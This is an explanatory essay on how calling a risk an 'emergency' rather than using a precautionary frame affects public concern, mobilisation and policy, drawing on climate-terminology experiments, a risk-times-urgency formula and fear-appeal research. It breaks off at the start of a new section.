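# Calling a technology risk an emergency: effects on public mobilisation and policy

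## What it means to call a risk an emergency

To call a risk an emergency is to present it as grave, immediate and in need of exceptional action. Campaigners, scientists and officials adopt this *emergency frame* when they think normal politics is too slow for the danger. An older, calmer alternative, the *precautionary frame*, presents a problem as an uncertain but serious risk that justifies protective measures before anyone has proved harm. Precaution has had a place in environmental law since around 1970. "Emergency" became a common word for environmental problems only in the late 2010s, and people have since applied it to other dangers, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

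The vocabulary changed most abruptly in climate politics. People had long treated climate change mainly as a future risk, according to McHugh, Lemos and Morrison in *Risk?*, a 2021 review of research on crises and emergencies. Then, in 2019, "climate emergency" spread through the world's media. Oxford Dictionaries recorded a rise of 10,796% in the term's use over the previous year and made it the Word of the Year. Many of the scientists and activists who adopted it hoped it would push governments to act. McHugh and colleagues found "no simple answer" to whether it would.

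### One danger described two ways

Suppose a company sells an engineered soil bacterium that supplies crops with nitrogen. Some ecologists suspect that the bacterium spreads into forests, where it might displace microbes that trees need.

An ecologist using the precautionary frame might tell the regulator that nobody yet knows whether the bacterium leaves the fields, but that the damage could be permanent if it does. She would ask the regulator to limit sales to monitored farms until the company shows that the bacterium stays in the fields, and to review the restriction when the trials end. A colleague using the emergency frame might say that the bacterium is already spreading and that nobody will be able to recall it after the spring planting. He would want the minister to halt sales this week and send crews to destroy the stocks.

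| | Precautionary frame | Emergency frame |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious, perhaps irreversible | Grave, perhaps irreversible |
| Probability | Unknown or disputed, but credible | High enough to act on at once |
| Time left | Enough to study the danger while limiting exposure | Short and running out |
| Response required | Proportionate measures, open to revision | Exceptional action now |
| Who may order it | Regulators and legislatures under ordinary rules | Leaders with exceptional authority |

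The two ecologists hardly differ about severity. In the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments also reserved precaution for threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so precaution is a frame for serious dangers.

They differ more about probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk in the strict sense, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities for them. Defenders of precaution offer it as a guide for decisions under uncertainty. Under the Rio wording, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, demands more. Under it, people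 should take precautionary measures, and whoever proposes the activity should carry the burden of proof.

Precaution sets no deadline for action. The OECD guide *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites two economists who describe precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. Under this approach, regulators may wait if they actively monitor the danger. They should keep their measures proportionate to the possible harm and revise them as evidence comes in.

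Calling a risk an emergency implies that time is short. Wilson and Orlove (2019), in *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, compare the word with related terms. "Catastrophe" conveys only the size of the damage. "Crisis" implies a turning point, though not necessarily a way out. "Urgency" implies time pressure but not necessarily a threat, since an opportunity can be urgent too. For "emergency" they draw on the geographer Ben Anderson, who finds two ideas of time in the word, a present in which delay is itself dangerous and an interval during which action can still make a difference. On this reading, the word implies some hope, because a danger that nobody can now affect is a disaster and no longer an emergency.

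Having less time also affects who makes the decisions. The Wingspread wording requires decisions about precaution to be open, informed and democratic, and to include the people they may affect. McHugh and colleagues found that government in emergencies commonly involves a smaller and more powerful group of decision-makers, an executive that gains power over the legislature, and radical measures with less initial oversight. Political scientists use the term *securitisation* for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies breaking normal political rules. A speaker can call a risk an emergency without wanting any of this, and the minister in the bacterium case may have ordinary powers to halt sales. But saying that there is no time to deliberate is already part of an argument for letting fewer people decide.

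### Putting numbers on an emergency

In 2019 the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and six colleagues tried to turn the word into a quantity. They argued in *Nature* that tipping points, thresholds past which certain kinds of damage become unavoidable even if temperatures later fall, had put the planet in a state of emergency. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate tipping points*, a press release from the institute that one of the seven directed, presents their formula as a product of risk and urgency. Globaia's *How likely is the harm, if we do nothing?* (2026), an online explainer, writes it out in full:

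E = R × U = (p × D) × (τ ÷ T)

The risk, *R*, is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *p*, multiplied by the damage if it happens, *D*. The urgency, *U*, is the reaction time, *τ* (tau), divided by the time left, *T*. Reaction time is how long people need to mount an effective response, and the time left is how long a response could still prevent the harm. Down To Earth's *Scientists confirm that we are indeed in a climate emergency* reports that the scientists call a situation an emergency only if risk and urgency are both high, and that once the reaction time exceeds the time left, "we have lost control".

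Some invented numbers show how the parts interact. Damage runs on a scale from 0 to 100, and times are in months.

| Case | p | D | τ | T | Risk | Urgency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil bacterium, no recall plan | 0.10 | 100 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Pipe coating that slowly poisons groundwater | 0.95 | 100 | 24 | 480 | 95 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| Soil bacterium, recall plan ready | 0.10 | 100 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

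The bacterium will probably do no harm, yet it scores more than four times as high as a pipe coating that is almost certain to do damage. The coating scores lower because the town has forty years to replace the pipes and needs only two. Its expected damage is still more than nine times that of the bacterium, so the town should spend a good deal of money on it, through its ordinary budget and timetable.

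In the third row, the bacterium is the same, but the authorities have prepared a recall that takes three months instead of twenty-four, and the score falls to an eighth of what it was. Whether a risk is an emergency in this sense therefore depends partly on institutions, and people can sometimes end an emergency by preparing for it.

Multiplying risk by urgency does not capture the condition that both must be high. If the bacterium had a probability of only 1% and the time left were 1.2 months, the risk would fall to 1 and the urgency would rise to 20, so the score would again be 20 despite the low risk. The score also keeps rising after control is lost, growing without limit as *T* approaches zero. By then the planned response is useless and, on Anderson's account, the interval that makes something an emergency has closed. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, one of the seven scientists, illustrated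 this with the *Titanic*, whose crew, past the critical point, could only move passengers into rescue boats, if there were any.

The time left also depends on which outcome one wants to avoid. In Air Mail's *When is an emergency really an emergency?* (2019), Schellnhuber estimates that at most about 30 years are left to limit warming to less than 2°C, and that removing carbon from the world economy will take at least 20. This gives an urgency of at least two thirds, which is worrying but compatible with control. In the *Nature* article, he and his colleagues put the reaction time at 30 years at least and wrote that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, which would make the urgency enormous. Both estimates date from 2019 and differ mainly because one measures the time to a temperature limit and the other the time to a tipping point.

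A date of this kind depends on several choices. *Threshold, budget and deadline* describes how researchers convert a temperature limit into a budget of permissible carbon emissions, then convert that budget into the number of years left if emissions stay at their present level. Both conversions are legitimate, but a different limit or a different assumption about future emissions gives a different deadline.

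The formula also doesn't account for disagreement about probability. If one group of experts puts the bacterium's probability of harm at 1% and another at 50%, its score could be anywhere from 2 to 100, and the formula can't show which estimate to use. Lenton and his colleagues faced this problem when some scientists called a global tipping point highly speculative. According to Down To Earth, they replied that one must err on the side of caution when the impact is so large and irreversible, which is a precautionary argument. They relied on it where their probability estimates were weakest, and other emergency claims about unprecedented events will probably also need precautionary arguments.

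The response itself may also do harm. Suppose that a sudden ban on the bacterium cuts harvests and causes damage worth 15 on the same scale. The expected damage from the bacterium is only 10, so even a ban that prevented all of it would leave people worse off on average, yet the score is still 20. Precaution at least partly addresses this problem. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, as summarised by the OECD, officials should examine the potential benefits and costs of both action and inaction, although critics complain that it neglects cases where reducing one risk increases another.

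A definition of emergency can steer people towards a particular response. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies (2009)* reserves the term for severe consequences that arrive too fast for even immediate emissions cuts to avert much of them. Anyone who accepts that definition has already set aside emissions cuts as the remedy and will look for another, in this case deliberate intervention in the climate, which carries its own dangers.

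### Four things that go by the same name

Evidence about "emergency" comes from studies of quite different things, and the bacterium helps to separate them.

Calling a risk an emergency is different from describing it in alarming detail. If a newspaper editor changes "the soil bacterium problem" to "the soil bacterium emergency" and leaves the rest of the article alone, only the word has changed. A charity's leaflet can be alarming without using the word at all, for example by showing photographs of dying forests and warning that the damage will be permanent. Most real campaigns combine the two, so a campaign's success or failure gives little information about the effect of the word by itself.

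Next, the town council passes a resolution stating that a bacterium emergency exists. If the resolution creates no new legal powers, it is a *symbolic declaration*. Climate emergency declarations by local councils are typically symbolic. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* traces the first of them to Darebin, Australia, in 2016. A council may also allocate money or adopt a plan at the same meeting, but it does so using powers it already had.

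Finally, a *legal declaration* is an official act that activates powers, duties or funds reserved for emergencies, as when the minister signs an order under an emergency statute that allows inspectors to enter farms without a warrant. Such a declaration normally has to meet a legal test. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the Convention* (2023) explains that European states may suspend some of their human rights obligations only in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only through measures that the situation strictly requires. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) explains that Congress has delegated many emergency powers to the President over some 230 years, within limits. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the World Health Organization can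 declare under the International Health Regulations, is also a legal declaration in this sense.

Even careful summaries mix the four. *Experts split over effectiveness of climate emergency declarations* (Vowles, 2021) is a University of Sussex summary of James Patterson and colleagues' review of dozens of studies. Its list of the benefits and dangers of declaring emergencies includes inspiration from school strikes, the weak effect of dystopian images on individual behaviour, anti-littering campaigns that increased littering, and the abuse of emergency powers by authoritarian governments. All of these may be real, but the littering campaigns are evidence about persuasive messages and the abuse of powers is evidence about law. Neither is much evidence of what happens when a town council in a stable democracy passes a resolution. Utrecht University's summary of the same review, *Declaring sustainability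 issues as emergencies*, adds that the dangers of hasty decisions probably depend on how robust a democracy is.

### From attention to implementation

Whether a warning "worked" is also ambiguous, because campaigners want several outcomes and, in practice, one can occur without the others. *Attention* means that people notice the warning, and *concern* means that they say it worries them. *Salience* means that they rank the issue above others, and *policy support* means that they support a policy. *Mobilisation* is action by members of the public to influence decisions, such as signing, protesting, contacting representatives or voting on the issue. *Policy uptake* is the adoption of a measure by a public body, and *implementation* is carrying it out.

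Suppose the ecologists warn a town of 10,000 adults about the bacterium. About 7,000 hear of it, and 5,000 tell a pollster they are worried. Only 300 rank it among their top three issues, because most people care more about rents and the hospital. Yet 6,000 support a moratorium, more than are worried, because it would cost most of them nothing and some already dislike the company. Eighty people write to a councillor. The council passes the moratorium, mainly because its lawyer fears a lawsuit, but it hires nobody to inspect the farms, and the bacterium stays in the soil.

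A researcher in this town would report a success if they measured concern, but something close to a failure if they measured salience. A historian who saw the warning and then the moratorium might credit the letters for the moratorium, although the lawyer contributed more to it. Each step has its own causes, so a gain at one step may not carry over to the next, and a later step can happen without the earlier ones.

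The last gap, between adopting a measure and carrying it out, is well known in climate policy. McHugh and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that more than 1,000 US municipalities had committed to cutting carbon emissions, with limited means of tracking whether they did. They also describe "placebo policy", measures that show a government is doing something but don't address the causes of the problem. Pressure for a visible response makes such measures attractive, so an emergency frame could lead governments to adopt more policies but do very little to ensure they are carried out. According to Vowles, few of the climate emergency declarations adopted by 2019 came with new plans, administrative bodies or money.

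Researchers can study the early steps by experiment. *Framing* means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. In a typical framing experiment, some participants read about an "emergency" and others read the same text with a milder word. Researchers decide by chance who reads which version, which is called *random assignment*. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything except the text, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the text. Real declarations are not randomly assigned. Councils that declare a climate emergency were often keener on climate policy to begin with, so a simple comparison with other councils will overstate the declaration's effect.

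Experiments can still mislead. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the message has no effect. *Preregistration*, the practice of recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data, makes it harder to present a chance result as a discovery. *Advocacy to improve food security*, an Australian framing experiment, acknowledges that it ran many tests and relied partly on hypotheses fixed in advance to limit false positives. It also notes that it measured attitudes immediately after the message, so the effects may not last, and that participants saw only supportive messages, whereas in public debate people also hear the other side.

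Most such studies also measure only what people say. *More than scientists*, a study of climate messages and the people who deliver them, examines viewers' intentions, which are easier to state than to carry out. Someone who tells a researcher that she will write to her councillor still has to find the address, write the letter and make time to do it. Researchers can get closer to measuring behaviour by ending the survey with a real petition to sign or real money to donate, though signing a petition in a survey still takes less effort than attending a council meeting.

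## Whether the word "emergency" changes what people think

Several teams have run framing experiments that compare "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" with "climate change". None found that the stronger terms made people in general more worried or more willing to act. This is fairly good evidence about swapping one label for another but weaker evidence about campaigns, because the experiments could have missed small effects and most participants had already heard a great deal about the subject.

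### Three terms in a news tweet

In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed people mock Associated Press news tweets that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". According to the New Statesman (2021), 2,333 people took part. Each tweet had a headline, a picture and the opening of a story about climate impacts, such as wildfires, climate actions, such as states' climate plans, or both. Feldman and Hart used all nine combinations of term and story type, so they could separate the effect of the term from the effect of the story.

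Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that using "climate emergency" instead of "climate change" made no difference to people's fear or hope, their support for climate policies or the actions they said they intended to take. It also didn't change their *efficacy beliefs*, meaning beliefs that an action would work and that they could take it, alone or with others. It did make the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. Grist suggests that the phrase may sound alarmist. Readers probably expect neutral language from a news agency, whereas a campaign group's readers already know which side it is on, so the phrase might not have the same effect there.

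A story's subject mattered more than the term it used. Stories about impacts raised fear and lowered hope and efficacy beliefs, compared with stories about actions. This doesn't show whether people become more or less likely to act, because neither fear nor hope has a consistent effect on action.

Feldman and Hart's experiment lends some support to a warning about stories that dwell on damage, but none to the idea that the words "crisis" and "emergency" make people feel powerless. People who read those words felt about as afraid, and about as able to act, as people who read "climate change". The New Statesman missed this difference when it quoted a warning that crisis messaging fuels "a state of panic and powerlessness" and offered the experiment as support.

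### Five terms in a national survey

In *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 US residents from a national panel to answer a series of survey questions that used only one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice".

Close to 90% of people recognised "climate change" and "global warming", according to USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”*, a summary from the lead author's university. Only 33% recognised "climate justice", and "crisis" and "emergency" fell in between. Concern followed the same order, with Grist reporting around 70% for the two older terms, 65% for "crisis" and "emergency", and 48% for "climate justice". Urgency ratings were also highest for the older terms and lowest for "climate justice". Support for climate policies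 and willingness to eat less red meat were roughly the same whatever the term.

Political party made far more difference than wording. Among Democrats, 91% said they were concerned about "climate change", compared with 74% of independents and 37% of Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than ten times the difference in concern between "climate change" and "climate emergency". The university describes the results as strikingly different by party, while the researchers' article in The Conversation, *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), describes responses as similar among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Both descriptions can be true if the parties differed in their level of concern but reacted similarly to the change of terms.

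The 5-point gap in concern is harder to interpret because the term was part of the question, so the groups were answering slightly different questions. Someone who worries about climate change but doubts that it is an emergency might say she is concerned about "climate change" but hesitate to say the same about "the climate emergency", even though her opinion of the climate is the same in both cases. Feldman and Hart's design is less open to this problem because their participants saw the term in a news story before they answered any questions.

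The researchers advise avoiding "overheated language" and sticking with familiar terms. The university's claim that the gentler terms are more effective in general is an overstatement.

In the survey, those terms were associated with slightly more concern, but no term had a clear advantage on policy support, which campaigners presumably care about more.

### How large an effect the survey could have missed

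With 5,137 people in five roughly equal groups, each term had about 1,027 respondents. The *standard error* of a difference measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another. For concern at 70% and 65%, it is

SE = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,027 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 1,027) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 4 points. "Climate emergency" therefore drew less concern than "climate change" by somewhere between 1 and 9 points.

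This interval is approximate because the percentages are rounded and pollsters usually weight answers to match the population, which makes estimates less precise. If weighting increased the variance by half, the interval would extend almost to zero. But the results for "crisis" and "emergency" matched each other, as did those for the two older terms. Pooling each pair doubles the size of the groups and narrows the interval to between about 2 and 8 points. Either way, these figures are hard to reconcile with the hope that the stronger terms raise concern by a useful amount.

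The result for policy support is less conclusive. If 80% of people supported climate policies under both terms, the interval around a difference of zero would extend about 3.5 points in each direction, so the survey would be compatible with a modest gain or loss from "emergency". A survey of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of about 5 points. If the word added 3 points, or about eight million American adults, the survey would fail to detect the effect more often than not.

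Comparisons within a party are even less precise. If a third of each group were Republicans, comparing two terms among Republicans would involve about 340 people per term, and the interval would be about 7 points in each direction. Even if Republicans appeared to respond similarly to two terms, the true difference could be larger than the one found in the whole sample.

Feldman and Hart's experiment had about 780 people per term. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average ratings of about 0.14 standard deviations. The *standard deviation* measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the detectable difference is about a fifth of a point. The experiment could easily have missed anything much smaller.

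### Tests outside the United States

The widest test of the word "emergency" is in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024). It compared ten terms, including "climate emergency", "global heating" and "carbon pollution", in two studies with more than 6,000 participants. One study covered 63 countries and the other surveyed 1,601 adults in the United States. Participants read a definition and then answered questions about their willingness to act, with the term varying from person to person. Goldwert and colleagues found that the term had no effect on the share willing to act, which was 74% in the 63-country study and 57% in the US study. *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) reports that the US study also found no effect on concern or on support for policies such as carbon taxes.

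The 63-country study had an average of at most about 100 people per country, or roughly a dozen per term. That is enough to show that no term had a large advantage across all the countries together, but not whether "climate emergency" works in Brazil or fails in Japan. The US study had fewer than 200 people per term, so a comparison of two terms could have missed a difference of around 10 percentage points in the share willing to act.

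For *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, Hung and Bayrak (2020) surveyed 1,892 people in Taiwan by telephone in November 2019, using "climate change" with about half and "climate crisis" with the rest. They chose "crisis" over "emergency" because Taiwanese people knew it better, so the study is only indirect evidence about "emergency". Across 13 questions, they found no statistically significant difference in the sample as a whole. Average worry on a five-point scale was 4.05 with "climate change" and 4.07 with "climate crisis", and the issue's importance for voting was 3.34 and 3.35 respectively.

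The study did find differences in some subgroups, which it describes as partly a backlash. When the question called the subject a crisis, men reported talking about it less often, and people with hierarchical values had less faith in collective action. But women were slightly more willing to reduce their own impact, and people with fatalistic values were more worried.

I would not build much on these subgroup results.

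Hung and Bayrak tested 13 questions in ten subgroups, a total of 130 comparisons. They found eight significant differences at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce six or seven on average. Four of the eight pass a stricter 1% threshold, where chance would produce one or two, so the finding that men talk less about a "crisis" may be real. Even if it is, a man who discusses the climate with his friends every week might say that he rarely discusses "the climate crisis", because he doesn't call it that.

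### Why the word might make so little difference

Bruine de Bruin blames unfamiliarity. "You can't be concerned about something that you're not familiar with," she told Grist. Her survey fits this explanation, since the least familiar term drew the least concern. A later study with some of the same researchers, *Do low-income groups respond more positively to “climate justice”* (Blyler, Barr and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,048 residents of Los Angeles County to the same five terms in the summer of 2023. "Climate justice" was again the least familiar term and drew the least concern, even among people on low incomes, who would gain most from it.

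Taken literally, though, Bruine de Bruin's statement is too strong. In her survey, 48% of people were concerned about "climate justice" but only 33% had heard of it, so some must have worked out what the unfamiliar phrase meant and worried about it. The terms differ in meaning as well as familiarity, and "justice" may put some people off for political reasons.

Unfamiliarity can explain why a new term does worse than an old one, but not why a well-known term does no better. "Climate crisis" had no overall effect in Taiwan, where a major newspaper had been using the phrase since 2007. Feldman explains her own result in almost the opposite way to Bruine de Bruin. She suspects that people have heard "crisis" and "emergency" so often that they no longer notice them. One count cited by Grist found "climate emergency" 76 times more common in 2021 than in 2018. If both researchers are right, a term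 might go from too unfamiliar to too familiar without ever having much effect.

People may also have already made up their minds. Bernauer and McGrath argue in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2015) that people arrive at an experiment "pre-treated" by years of competing claims about the climate. One more message then changes little, except perhaps among people who know little or have weak opinions about the subject.

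The history of "global warming" is consistent with this. In a national experiment in January 2014, the Center for Climate Change Communication (2014) found that "global warming" engaged Americans' emotions more than "climate change" and was associated with more support for action. A decade later, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found concern at about 70% for both terms. Researchers had once found that more Americans believed in "climate change" than in "global warming", but a later test with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia did not reproduce that result, according to *Researchers once found that people believe in “climate change” more than “global warming”* (The Psychologist, 2020). The labels may have lost their effect as opinions hardened, the two terms may have come to mean the same thing to most people, or some of the early results may have been due to chance.

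Concern among Democrats, at 91%, may already be too high to rise much further, but that can't explain why it didn't rise among Republicans, at 37%. Settled opinion remains a good explanation for Republicans. If it is right, researchers would be more likely to find an effect of the word by testing it on a newer danger.

Finally, the exposure may have been too brief. Feldman and Hart's participants read a few short tweets, so the study could not test what happens when people meet a term every day for years. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because the same tweets changed fear, hope and efficacy beliefs when the subject of the story changed, although a story about wildfires gives readers much more to react to than a single word does. Repetition may matter for other kinds of message. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues,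 2026) cites experiments by Dasandi and colleagues in which repeated exposure to messages stressing immediacy and local relevance increased support for climate policy, though those messages changed much more than a label.

### Other ways of presenting the same policy

Changing the stated reason for a policy is a larger intervention than changing a word, but it also tends to have little effect on average. Bernauer and McGrath gave 1,664 Americans texts that justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, its economic benefits, its health benefits or its effect on communities. They found no robust differences in policy support, intended behaviour or willingness to act as an environmentally minded citizen. They also suspect that many similar null results go unpublished, which would make framing look more powerful in the published studies than it is.

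Lindahl and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Everyone rated the same three European Union proposals, on renewable energy, energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax. Before rating them, half read an introduction about floods, droughts and food shortages caused by climate change, and the other half read one about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the energy shortage that followed. Both introductions mentioned crises, so the experiment compares two reasons for the policies and does not test the word "emergency".

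Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.76 with the climate reason and 4.79 with the energy reason, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the sample was large, the researchers' interval for the effect of the climate reason was narrow, running from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.02, so any average gain was tiny.

The average combines effects that went in opposite directions in different groups. The researchers had asked people which recent crisis had most changed how they saw their future, and grouped them by their answers. The effects cancel out when weighted by each group's share of the sample.

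| Crisis ranked first | Share of sample | Effect of the climate reason | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 24.2% | +0.241 | +0.058 |
| Energy | 17.4% | +0.092 | +0.016 |
| Health | 17.2% | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Immigration | 19.9% | −0.173 | −0.034 |
| Economy | 21.3% | −0.316 | −0.067 |
| Everyone | 100% | | about −0.03 |

The effects for energy and health could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the other three. The climate reason raised support among people who already put the climate first and lowered it among those who put immigration or the economy first. In a country where more people put the climate first, the same text would have raised average support. These groups need some caution, because the introduction may have influenced how some people ranked the crises. About 22% of those who read the energy introduction fell into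 the economy group, compared with 20% of those who read the climate introduction, which is a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

The word "emergency" could divide people in the same way, pleasing some and irritating others, and an average effect of zero would not show this. Feldman and Hart found no difference between liberals and conservatives, but they did not group people by the crisis that mattered most to them, which is how Lindahl and colleagues found the largest differences.

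### What a null result means for a campaign

The experiments count against one popular argument for the word. About 70% of Americans said they were concerned when the question used the term "climate change", although an opinion piece in the *Guardian*, quoted by Grist, claimed that "until we call it a crisis, no one will listen." Changing the label in a leaflet will probably not raise public concern much, at least on an issue as familiar as the climate.

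This kind of experiment may not detect the effects of a campaign, which does more than change a word in a leaflet. Suppose that campaigners in the town with the soil bacterium put up "bacterium emergency" posters for a year, and concern rises from 30% to 50% as a result. A researcher then sends half the residents a leaflet about the bacterium "emergency" and the other half the same leaflet about the bacterium "problem". Both halves have seen the posters, so about 50% of each is concerned. The researcher would be right to conclude that the leaflet's wording made no difference, but wrong to conclude that the posters had no effect.

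The word may also affect editors and ministers, whom these surveys barely sample. If "climate emergency" leads editors to run more stories or a minister to put the subject on the cabinet's agenda, the public could hear more about climate change, whatever it is called. Feldman sees the new vocabulary as part of a broader shift among journalists, politicians and scientists towards treating the climate as deserving immediate attention. Her experiment could not show whether the words helped to cause that shift or only reflected it.

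Effects on mobilisation are especially hard to detect because mobilisation depends on small minorities. In the town of 10,000 adults, 80 people, or 0.8%, wrote to a councillor. If the word "emergency" had raised this to 1.2%, the council would have received 120 letters instead of 80. In a survey with 1,027 people per term, the same effect would mean about 12 letter-writers in one group and 8 in the other, and researchers would have only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, they would need nearly 10,000 people in each group. The experiments on labels are all far smaller, and they mostly measure what people say they would do.

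Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) argues that precise terms matter in journalism, policy and law whether or not they prompt anyone to act. On this view, the choice between "change" and "emergency" depends first on which description is accurate. Whether or not the word persuades anyone, accuracy gives scientists a reason to say "emergency" only if they believe that the time left to prevent serious damage is nearly gone.

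## How alarm leads to action or to withdrawal

The word "emergency" seems to make little difference by itself, but the rest of a message can frighten people. In Feldman and Hart's experiment, stories about climate damage raised fear whichever term they used. A frightened person may try to deal with the danger or stop thinking about it. For about seventy years, psychologists have studied which response follows, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and road accidents. They call such messages *fear appeals*.

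### Judging the threat, then the response

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the *extended parallel process model* in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages persuade people and others fail. Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* describes it as the most frequently used theory of such messages today.

In the model, people make two judgements, one after the other. They first judge how severe the threatened harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Someone who thinks the harm would be minor or is unlikely to affect them feels little fear and stops paying attention.

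People who find a threat serious become afraid, then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Together, these judgements make up their efficacy belief. If efficacy seems high enough for the threat, they try to control the danger; otherwise, they try to control their fear. In the examples from *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who are controlling the danger look for information or plan to get vaccinated, whereas those who are controlling their fear avoid the subject, play down the risk or reject the message.

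Making a message more alarming should therefore help only while people still believe in the response. Past that point, it should make them less likely to act. The model has no common scale for threat and efficacy, so nobody can predict where that point lies. This also makes the model hard to refute, because a researcher whose message failed can always suppose that the audience had passed that point.

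*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the model to environmental as well as health risks, so the model should cover the soil bacterium. Suppose campaigners deliver one of two leaflets to each house in the town. Both explain that the bacterium has reached forty farms, that it will probably enter the town woods after the spring planting, and that nobody will then be able to remove it. The first ends by saying that time is running out to save the forest. The second adds that the council will vote on a moratorium on Tuesday, that two of its nine councillors are undecided, and that sixty emails persuaded the same council to stop a quarry last year. It also gives the undecided councillors' addresses.

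A resident who never visits the woods throws away either leaflet. Her neighbour walks there every day with her children, and both leaflets frighten her. The second leaflet gives her reason to think an email would help and a way to send one in five minutes, so she writes. After reading the first, she can find nothing to do that seems enough to meet the danger. She might look for a way to help, but the model predicts that she is more likely to throw the leaflet away and decide that campaigners always exaggerate.

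Both women may tell a pollster a week later that they aren't worried, one because she was never afraid and the other because she was so afraid that she talked herself out of it. The first needs better evidence that the bacterium threatens her, and the second needs something she can do about it. A researcher could tell them apart only by measuring fear soon after people read the leaflet.

### The evidence from 248 samples

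*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder message or none. The researchers combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one measure and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the messages recommended (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be more favourable to its advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear appeals had no effect.

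Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Comparison | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message says that the action works or is manageable | 0.43 | 92 |
| No such statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Message stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

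Effects were also slightly larger in samples with more women.

The first two rows support the model's claim that efficacy matters. Messages that didn't explain how to reduce the risk still moved people in the intended direction on average, but only about half as far as messages that did. This doesn't support the warning in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a plain-language summary, that such messages can backfire. More frightening content didn't do harm on average either. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels, the difference was −0.05, but the interval around it runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

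Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their conclusion describes averages for the categories they compared, so a particular message could still backfire. Effects varied far more from sample to sample than chance would produce. The published figures imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 around the average of 0.29. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter would be below zero.

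The studies with efficacy statements may also have differed from the others in topic, audience or other ways, which weakens the comparison in the first two rows. Experiments that vary the statement within a single study avoid this problem, but two in the collection had conflicting results. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, a more frightening message had almost no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81). In Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on exercise, the effect was 1.42 without an efficacy message and 1.22 with a full one. The second experiment deserves less weight because it had only 40 people in each comparison, against nearly 280 in the first.

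Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear, and some messages may have worked through disgust or anger instead. The collection is therefore much better evidence about the effects of frightening messages than about the steps in Witte's model.

There is less evidence on behaviour than on attitudes. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Many emergency messages probably stress only severity, since they describe a grave danger to the world without showing readers how it would affect them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people took a tetanus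 vaccine.

Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites Kok and colleagues, who believe that such appeals work only in very rare cases. That view is hard to defend for attitudes and intentions, given the pooled average effect, but it is more plausible for lasting changes in behaviour.

### Why political action may be different

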